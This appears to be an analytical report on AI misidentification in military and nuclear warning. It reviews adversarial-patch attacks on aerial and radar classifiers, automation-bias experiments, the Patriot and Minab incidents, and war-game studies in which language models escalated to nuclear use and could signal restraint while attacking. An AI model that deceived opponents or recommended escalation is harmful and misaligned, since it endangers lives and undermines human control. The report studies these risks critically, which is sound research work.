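Most published experiments try to hide a vehicle or aircraft from software that searches overhead images. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) is an early one by Dutch researchers, some of them at the defence ministry. They digitally added small patterns to aircraft in satellite images. Each pattern covered about 1% of the rectangle around the aircraft. They measured average precision, a score that rewards a detector for finding every object without raising false alarms.

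Other researchers tested printed patterns outdoors. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put the patterns on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around the cars, then filmed from a tenth floor and from a drone. Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at RAND, used a drone to film a jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert.

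Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the car experiment digitally. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated physical changes to objects that a radar-image classifier had to identify. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed patterns that a particular printer could reproduce, then photographed them on two model vehicles.

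In every test in the table, the attacker had full knowledge of the program under attack.

| Test | Task | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Find aircraft | Digital | Average precision of 38%, against 94% with a random pattern of the same size |
| Du and colleagues | Find cars | Outdoors | Confidence fell by 25–80% |
| Woo and Lee | Find cars | Digital | Average precision fell from 56% to 4–11% |
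| *SAIPAS* | Identify objects in radar images | Simulated | 99% fooled when the attacker knew the viewing angles, 37% when it had examples only from angles 90° apart |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Find vehicles | Printed, on models | Software found the vehicle in 21 of 21 pictures without the pattern and 21 of 21 with it |

Du and colleagues measured confidence rather than accuracy, and the two do not always fall together. If a detector reports any object that scores above 50%, it will miss a car that starts at 90% if the score falls by half, but still report it if the score falls by a quarter. The outdoor results in Woo and Lee's paper are Du and colleagues' figures, so they do not count as a second outdoor experiment.

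Hartnett and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Du and colleagues. They called their physical attacks "entirely ineffective" and thought that the real-world threat might be overstated. Different test conditions probably explain much of the disagreement. Du and colleagues designed their patterns using pictures of the street and car park where they later tested them, from heights of 40 and 60 metres. In Hartnett and colleagues' study, the target jeep was usually about 120 metres below the drone, in glare, dust and partial cover, and the attackers designed their patterns using pictures from elsewhere. They tried the patterns on programs they knew and on others they did not. Hartnett and colleagues caution that their study was not comprehensive and that some of their evaluations were qualitative.

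The 21 failures reported by Shrestha and colleagues are weaker evidence against such attacks than they might seem. In the paper's simulations, the attack succeeded 12.1% of the time for views from nearly overhead. If the printed patterns worked that often, 21 independent trials would still all fail about 7% of the time. The pictures came from only seven camera positions, and if each position counts as one trial, the chance of no successes rises to about 41%. The test is therefore too small to distinguish a useless pattern from one that works an eighth of the time.

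Almost all the public evidence on attacks against radar image classifiers comes from digital or simulated attacks. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) fooled several modern classifiers by slightly warping the images. They attribute part of the weakness to the classifiers' reliance on the background, which Shaya also found without any attack. To warp the images, an opponent would need access to the data after the radar had produced them. *SAIPAS* instead simulated changes to the object itself. The gap between its two results suggests that the viewing angle matters greatly. Satellite orbits are predictable, so the owner of a parked launcher might know the angle fairly well, but the crew of a moving one would find it harder to control.

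### Why digital attacks often fail outdoors

A digital attacker can design a separate pattern for each picture, but a printed pattern has to work on whatever picture the camera takes. Shrestha and colleagues measured the difference on 24 simulated pictures, using software that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel. Patterns designed for individual pictures succeeded on all 24, even when limited to printable colours, while a single printable pattern meant for every vehicle succeeded on 10.

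The patterns depend on fine detail, which is lost at a distance because fewer pixels cover the pattern. Against the same type of software, the success rate in simulation fell from 69% at heights of 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres. It also fell from 29% when the camera was almost overhead to zero when it was more than 60° off vertical. A 2-metre pattern was about 36 pixels wide at the resolution for which Shrestha and colleagues designed it, but would be about 7 pixels wide in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, such as those in one of Hartnett and colleagues' training sets. A missile launcher has room for a larger pattern, which might recover some of the effect.

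Exact placement is also easier on a screen. In Du and colleagues' digital tests, strips around a car reduced confidence more than a pattern on its roof. Outdoors, the roof patterns worked better, lowering the white car's score by 71–80% on the same street where the strips lowered it by 25%. Woo and Lee suggest that small shifts in position or viewpoint change how the strips line up with the car, whereas a roof pattern moves with it.

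Some digital results overstate the effect of a pattern's design because covering part of a vehicle with anything makes it harder to recognise. Woo and Lee's figures show that a random pattern on the roof caused about 70% of the drop in precision, and random strips beside the car about a third, although they attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations of four detectors, designed patterns outperformed an ordinary marking of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points. Du and colleagues' outdoor experiment had no random pattern for comparison.

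Finally, a real opponent may not know which program it has to fool, while attackers in the laboratory usually do. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives the same reason for caution in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025). It explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratory conditions, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings.

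This makes printed patterns a doubtful way to protect a missile launcher, but classifiers are still vulnerable to simpler methods. Hartnett and colleagues note that cheap, simple decoys and camouflage already exist, and that an adversarial pattern is interesting only if it works better. An opponent who knows nothing about the software could cause a miss by covering a launcher with a tarpaulin.

### Defences and what tests have found

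In adversarial training, the best-known defence, developers attack their own classifier and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. This helps most against attacks like the ones they tried. Hartnett and colleagues observe that defenders can usually counter a given attack, but attackers can then adopt a new one. In 2017, for example, independent tests by the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that two published defences failed against adversarial inputs.

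Another approach, input checking, is to find and remove a suspicious area before the image reaches the classifier. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 comparison of such defences in which locating a pattern did not reliably restore the detector's performance. They also suggest checking whether an object flickers in and out of successive video frames, but they test no defence themselves. Shrestha and colleagues also test no defence, but they suspect that printable patterns may be harder to find than digital ones because they contain less of the sharp detail that some checks rely on.

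Using several types of sensor should help more. Coloured ink that confuses a camera does not change a vehicle's temperature, and may do little to its radar echo. An opponent has to fool each sensor separately, or build a decoy with the right shape, heat and echo. But one who attacks all the sensors at once can make their errors coincide, so how often they are wrong together by chance in peacetime is weak evidence of how often a good decoy would fool them all.

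In 2019 DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against broad classes of attack on AI. The programme produced public tools for testing those defences. DARPA's successor programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is creating a team to attack military AI under more realistic conditions.

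SABER's targets include a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (laser distance measurement) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the attackers must consider several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about the systems. These conditions should address two weaknesses of the published experiments. AFCEA describes a schedule of four months of planning, then nine months with four exercises.

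DARPA does not appear to have published SABER's results. In explaining why it started the programme, DARPA wrote that nobody had practically demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager said that no well-developed way existed to assess AI already in use for such weaknesses. If the risks are this uncertain for vehicles and drones, which testers can run on a range, the public has even less basis for estimating an error rate in nuclear warning under deliberate attack.

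### Who gains from a wrong label

None of these experiments tried to make a conventional missile look nuclear, or the reverse. Adhikari and colleagues mention the nearest example, earlier work by Aurdal and colleagues on patterns that could make a classifier label a military ship as civilian. With dual-capable weapons, a deceiver may not need a pattern, because it can manipulate escorts and other clues around the weapon.

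Whether it would want to is another matter. The table sets out the possible gains and dangers.

| Deception | Possible gain | Danger if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launcher looks conventional | The opponent overlooks it | The opponent bombs it during a conventional war |
| A conventional launcher looks nuclear | The opponent hesitates to attack it | The opponent thinks nuclear use is near |
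| A conventional missile in flight looks nuclear | Very little | The opponent fires nuclear weapons in reply |
| A decoy looks like a nuclear launcher | The opponent cannot find or destroy the real ones | The nuclear force seems larger or more active than it is |
| A decoy looks like a conventional launcher | The opponent wastes weapons on it | Little, unless the opponent later suspects it is nuclear |

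A nuclear weapon disguised as a conventional one loses some of its value as a deterrent, since an opponent who does not know about it cannot fear it. If an opponent bombs the weapon believing it is a conventional launcher, the owner may regard the strike as an attack on its nuclear forces.

Making a conventional launcher look nuclear has the opposite problem. The disguise may protect the launcher for weeks, but it becomes dangerous when the crew fires. The owner would then want the opponent to recognise immediately that the missile is conventional, after weeks of persuading the opponent that it was nuclear. A state that plans to use a conventional missile therefore has a strong interest in labelling it honestly shortly before launch, more so than a state that only wants to threaten.

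Jamming or blinding a warning sensor can also defeat the attacker's purpose, because it may hide a missile but alarm the opponent. Spoofing a nuclear attack would rarely benefit the state that the victim would blame, but it could benefit one of the third parties Horowitz mentions, if that party wanted two nuclear powers to fight. The victim would have to work out within minutes both that the attack was false and that the apparent attacker had not faked it.

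### Geist's case for deception

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI will help those who hide at least as much as those who search. He sees this as a benefit because it would help protect mobile missiles and submarines, which many analysts fear AI will find so reliably that a disarming strike becomes possible.

His first reason, as Lin explains in a review of the book, is that more data does not solve the problem of false data. To decide which reports to ignore, analysts need some theory of which sources are reliable. Any further reports they use to test that theory may also be false.

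The second reason is that the computation needed to combine many sensor readings into one view of the battlefield can grow as data is added, in the hardest cases beyond what any available computer can provide. Twenty launchers seen in two pictures can be matched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Quick methods exist for two pictures, but no known method always finds the best match quickly across three or more. Lin points out that this argument concerns the worst case and that a real battlefield may be easier. Approximate answers may also be good enough if the assumptions behind them are right.

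A state hiding its launchers has an advantage because it knows them and can test countermeasures on them, while the searcher has to guess what those countermeasures are. Geist and Blumenthal propose "fog of war machines", automated planners that would combine decoys, fake signals and careful placement of real equipment to confuse an opponent's sensors and software. Such deception worked without AI in the Second World War, when British planners persuaded Germany to expect the Allied landing at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy.

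A simple model shows why decoys can strengthen deterrence. Suppose a state has L launchers and D perfect decoys, and an attacker has W missiles, each of which destroys one target. If there are more targets than missiles,

expected surviving launchers = L × (1 − W ÷ (L + D))

Twenty launchers without decoys would not survive an attack by 50 missiles. With 80 decoys, ten would survive on average, and the attacker would have less than a one in ten million chance of destroying all twenty. An attacker who knew this would have little reason to try a disarming strike.

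The defender could also risk waiting to see whether an alarm is real, instead of launching on warning. Horowitz similarly argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it should be to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. On this reasoning, an attacker's AI that mistakes decoys for real targets could make false warnings of attack less dangerous.

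### Deception and the danger of false alarms

If the opponent's classifier cannot tell the 80 decoys from real launchers, the opponent counts 100 nuclear launchers where there are 20. If the decoys leave their bases during a crisis, this looks to the opponent like a massive preparation for nuclear war. Decoys that stay outside all year would cause less alarm, but the opponent would have more time to learn to recognise them.

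It matters whether deception can hide where launchers are without also confusing an opponent about whether an attack has begun. An inflatable launcher produces no rocket exhaust, so it should not set off an infrared warning satellite. To that extent, the two kinds of confusion are separate. But errors about missiles on the ground may be more dangerous, as Acton argues.

Geist's broader proposals make the separation harder. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes his idea of "engineered multistability", in which a state designs situations so that the evidence supports several contradictory readings. This might prevent an attack if it confuses a planner choosing targets, but if an officer has a few minutes to judge a warning, one of those readings might be that a nuclear attack is under way. Wehsener and colleagues, who held an exercise and discussions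 with specialists in AI and nuclear command, list decision paralysis and inadvertent escalation among the possible results of poisoned data.

It is hard to predict how leaders would respond if they knew that an opponent could fool their sensors. They may distrust an alarm and wait, as Petrov did, or they may lower their threshold for action because they fear that the sensors will miss a real attack.

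Deception also reassures the state using it only if that state believes it works. Geist and Blumenthal quote the strategist Paul Bracken as saying that this effectiveness is hard to prove. A state can test its decoys on its own sensors but seldom on its opponent's, and the experiments with printed patterns show how poorly results can carry over. The evidence therefore supports Geist's argument better for concealment, movement and realistic decoys than for patterns aimed at a particular classifier.

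Geist accepts part of the objection. He and Blumenthal wrote that a world in which deception dominates would be "more jittery", because states would know that they could not see what an opponent was hiding. Even sincere attempts at openness might look staged. That matters most for a state that wants to prove a missile is conventional, since its opponent would have good reason to disbelieve the proof.

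Horowitz notes that AI is too new in nuclear forces for anyone to measure its effect on stability. Until there is such evidence, the case for using decoys to protect launchers is plausible, but interfering with an opponent's warning sensors or their software adds little protection and could cause a false alarm, which the deceiver needs to avoid.

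## How operators and AI advisers act on wrong identifications

A wrong label does no harm until somebody acts on it. Usually a person has to accept it first, and that person can refuse, as Petrov did in 1983. Researchers have measured how often people accept wrong advice in simple identification tasks. The evidence from war is a handful of accidents, and the evidence on language models that recommend a response comes from simulated crises.

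### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as when an officer believes a false alarm. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when an officer overlooks a real attack that the system missed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a program's advice despite evidence that the program is more reliable than one's own judgement.

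Following advice that turns out to be wrong is not always a sign of bias. Suppose an object belongs to one of two equally common categories, a person identifies it correctly with probability h, an adviser does so with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

P(adviser is right | they disagree) = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

When a person and an AI adviser disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right than wrong if it is more accurate than the person. If the person is right 77% of the time and the adviser 90%, the adviser is right in 73% of their disagreements. The person should switch to the adviser's answer, but will still be wrong in 27% of those cases. The person trusts the adviser too much when they overestimate its accuracy or stop looking at evidence that would settle the matter.

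Time pressure encourages automation bias, because checking takes time. Users who cannot see how a program reached its answer may accept a bad answer because they cannot check it, or reject a good one because nobody can explain it to them. Even among professionals, a confident-looking display can outweigh contrary evidence. In a flight-simulator experiment that Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992, an automated checklist showed pilots an instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the instruction. Only a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

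Good past performance also makes people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose a program makes 100 mistakes and its users catch 90. An improved version makes 10, but its users have relaxed and catch 2. Uncaught mistakes have fallen only from 10 to 8.

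Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting a correct identification. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with a wrong identification.

### Identifying aircraft with help from an AI

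Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on these errors in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which *International Studies Quarterly* published in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

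Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. Horowitz and Kahn also randomly varied whether the advice was right. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice.

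People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often in the harder rounds and when the adviser was described as extensively tested. An extensively tested human persuaded them slightly more than an extensively tested AI, but among advisers still in testing, the AI was more persuasive.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice, with a probability of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but don't yet recognise its limits.

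Some switches were to correct answers, and the paper gives no overall rate for switches to wrong ones. The closest figures cover only people who had done poorly during practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches that changed whether the answer was correct went from right to wrong. Among those with the most background, about 30% did.

The task was also very hard for most participants. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who do barely better than chance have little reason to prefer their own answer, so much of the switching may have been sensible. The advice was right only about half the time, even from advisers with "extensive" testing, but participants could not have known that.

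### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
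| Average score in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is about twice the one above it because the AI was wrong in about half the trials. The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain the gap.

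Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups refused correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The figure for civilians is based on 1,592 trials, close to the number expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (702 people × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions = 1,560). If those rounds were all included, people who had already answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI agreed were counted as refusing its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's first answer.

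Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group. The cadets did respond to the description of its testing, switching in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had extensive testing and 4.6% when it did not. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets base their trust on good reasons. But test results can mislead users when conditions change. The Air Force's 2021 target-recognition software had performed well until the sensor and angle changed, so a user who relied on its earlier results would have trusted it when it was no longer reliable.

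The experiment suggests that training may help, but it cannot prove that training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. West Point selects its cadets, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become familiar. The cadets were also students answering a survey for a little course credit, and experienced officers could do better or worse. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

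Even the cadets' low rate of 8.3% would matter if false alarms were frequent. In the earlier example of 1,000 missiles, the classifier raised about ten false nuclear alarms. If an officer had an 8.3% chance of believing each one, independent of the others, the chance of believing at least one would be 58%. At the civilians' rate of 18.2%, it would be 87%. Nobody knows the real rate for missile warning, where officers have other sensors to consult and far more reason to hesitate than someone sorting pictures of aircraft.

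### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot's software applied fixed rules to radar tracks, whereas modern classifiers learn from examples. But its operators faced much the same problem as users of those classifiers, because they had very little time to discover that the machine had misidentified an object.

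On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Tornado's descent matched a classification rule that was very broad because it had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the rule should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

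As a second check, the battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, which limited what its crew knew about nearby air traffic.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They appeared to be the target, and they fired. According to the inquiry, their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

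On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that the crew received an order to make their launchers ready, not to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, this crew was supervising the weapon but did not make the final decision to fire.

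In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record and found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the system was designed to counter. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have made about four such errors.

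*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of its case studies, and argues that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. Attributing such incidents to automation bias puts most of the blame on the crews, but the paper points out that procedures can also instruct people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior commanders. This explanation fits the Tornado case better, since the crew did roughly what the Army had trained them to do.

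A nuclear crew that mistakenly believed its base was the target would face a similar choice, but waiting would help only if further tracking could correct the mistake.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Some counts are as high as 175. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described an official finding that a US missile had hit the school because of a "targeting error".

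By September the Pentagon had still not published its full inquiry. The public knew about it only through officials, who told journalists that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI.

*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report by 凤凰网 based on American coverage, gives the fullest account of the intelligence failure. US intelligence had identified the site as military years before. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

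Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir, which built Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, some users expected a safety check that Palantir did not think it was providing. They would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which is an error of omission, the kind that the aircraft experiments could not measure.

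The reports do not establish whether AI proposed the school as a target or merely displayed a record that people had created, nor how much weight investigators gave to each cause. AI is one of several causes in the findings the newsletter describes, so its headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates AI's role. President Trump had publicly blamed Iran, and as of 20 September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, according to 凤凰网. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The military also delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

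A stale record is a different failure from a misread image, such as when a classifier labels a picture of a school as a barracks. At Minab, as far as the reports show, the original label may have been correct when somebody entered it and become wrong when the use of the site changed. A better image classifier would not have helped unless somebody had run it on recent pictures and checked the target list against the results. The usual tests would not have revealed the problem either, because they check whether a program labels a picture correctly, not whether a database entry is out of date.

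Records go out of date even when nobody makes a mistake. If 2% of sites change their use each year and nobody updates the list, 15% of the entries will be wrong after eight years:

1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15

The 2% figure is invented, but even a small error rate is dangerous when forces strike many targets quickly. If 1% of the records behind the 1,000 targets struck on the war's first day had been out of date, US forces would have hit about ten wrong sites.

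Records about nuclear forces can become outdated in the same way. A database might list a missile brigade as conventional for years after the brigade received a nuclear role. Software could then recognise every launcher correctly and still label it conventional.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Minab is a single case, but in November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, tried to examine a larger number of strikes. Its study, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), divided them at December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition software arrived at a base in Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date.

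| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes and 19 to the higher average number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but that rise is uncertain. If strikes were independent, a difference of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

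AI could have contributed to both changes. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes, and false detections could have made individual strikes more dangerous. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration relaxed rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these decisions could have produced the same figures without AI.

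A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. Researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and according to the study, drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is close to impossible. The study's narrower conclusion is that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they also don't show that AI increased the harm.

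Shabibi describes a strike in which a correct detection may have led to a bad decision. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was treating it as a threat.

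### Language models as advisers in a crisis

So far the machine has supplied a label and people have chosen the response. A large language model could also recommend the response. Researchers have studied how such models might behave by putting them in charge of fictional countries.

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight copies of the same model each governed a country for 14 turns and chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to a nuclear strike. The test covered five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and even when the scenario began without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare and came most often from that version of GPT-4.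 The models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 in all. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could signal restraint and still attack. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

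At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or made a concession, even when losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

The rules also included accidents, which made some actions more violent than the ones the model had chosen. The opponent was told about the action but not that it was an accident. This is the closest the games came to a wrong identification, since the opponent had to respond to an act it could easily misread.

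The 21 games used only three models and a small set of scenarios that Payne designed to be severe, so they are not independent samples of real crises. The result of 20 out of 21 therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons. The models also played leaders rather than advisers. They may have treated the exercise as a game to win, and their training data contains plenty of fiction and strategic theory in which nuclear weapons are used. A real adviser would have different instructions, and a person could ignore its advice.

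Payne had no human players in the same scenarios, so it is harder to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) did compare models, though older ones, with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Humans and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and how the researchers had set up the simulation. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor stand-ins for particular people.

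These games give reason not to assume that a language model will treat nuclear use as unthinkable just because its developers trained it to be helpful and harmless. They also suggest that a short deadline, which is typical of missile warning, can change a model's behaviour. Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne tested whether a model would question a false "nuclear" label if the sensor data behind it contradicted it, which is the most important question for misidentification. An experiment could test this by giving the same model a correct label, a false one and no label, and comparing its advice.

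A model that reasons well can still give bad advice if its input is wrong. If its prompt wrongly states as fact that an approaching missile is nuclear, the model may recommend a response suited to a nuclear attack. An officer who sees both the classifier's label and the model's recommendation may think that two systems independently reached the same conclusion, although the model simply accepted the label.

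### Could uncertainty make militaries more careful?

Michael Horowitz, one of the two researchers behind the aircraft experiment, is less pessimistic about the implications for nuclear stability. In his 2026 article on AI and strategic stability, he argues that uncertainty about how AI will perform may make militaries more cautious. Commanders who are unsure that a system will work have a reason to keep it away from decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic, most clearly decisions about nuclear weapons.

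A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) describes the usual worry that automation bias or algorithm aversion could lead militaries to adopt AI in dangerous ways, but adds that people tend to figure new technology out over time. The West Point results partly fit this view, since cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did, worried more about its dangers and accepted less of its bad advice.

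The actions of nuclear-armed states so far are also consistent with the argument. None is known to want AI in its formal nuclear decision procedures, and the Pentagon has moved more slowly to adopt it there than in intelligence and planning. Uncertainty has held the Pentagon back much less in conventional war. Maven spread quickly although the public figures for its accuracy are patchy. The military may know more than it has published, but at Minab some of the system's users reportedly did not know what the system checked.

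Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A state could therefore decide to automate despite its doubts, to make its threats more believable.

Horowitz's argument is strongest while the technology is new. A warning system could run for years in peacetime without a serious mistake, and its operators would have good reason to trust it more each year, even though it had never had to distinguish a conventional missile from a nuclear one in a war.

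## When a conventional attack is taken for a nuclear one

If officers accept a false "nuclear" label for an approaching missile, their leaders' options depend on how long the missile takes to arrive and on what the state plans to do before it lands.

### Thirty minutes to the United States

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute account of how the United States would respond to a Russian missile. The table combines Blair's timings with what a classifier could contribute, given what the sensors can record.

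| Minutes after launch | What happens | What a classifier could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the exhaust | Whether the heat comes from a missile |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat | The probable missile type |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers | A rough impact area |
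| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, recommends a response | Nothing new |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missile | A better estimate of the target |
| 10–17 | The president decides | The same estimate, updated |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and the Pentagon sends it | Nothing |
| 22–27 | US missiles leave their silos | Nothing |
| 27–30 | The incoming warheads explode | Nothing, since the explosion shows whether they were nuclear |

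At minute 4 the teams report on a nuclear threat, although no sensor has measured a warhead. This matters little for Russia's intercontinental missiles, which are all nuclear weapons. If the missile could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, the teams would have to guess which it carried or rely on a program's estimate.

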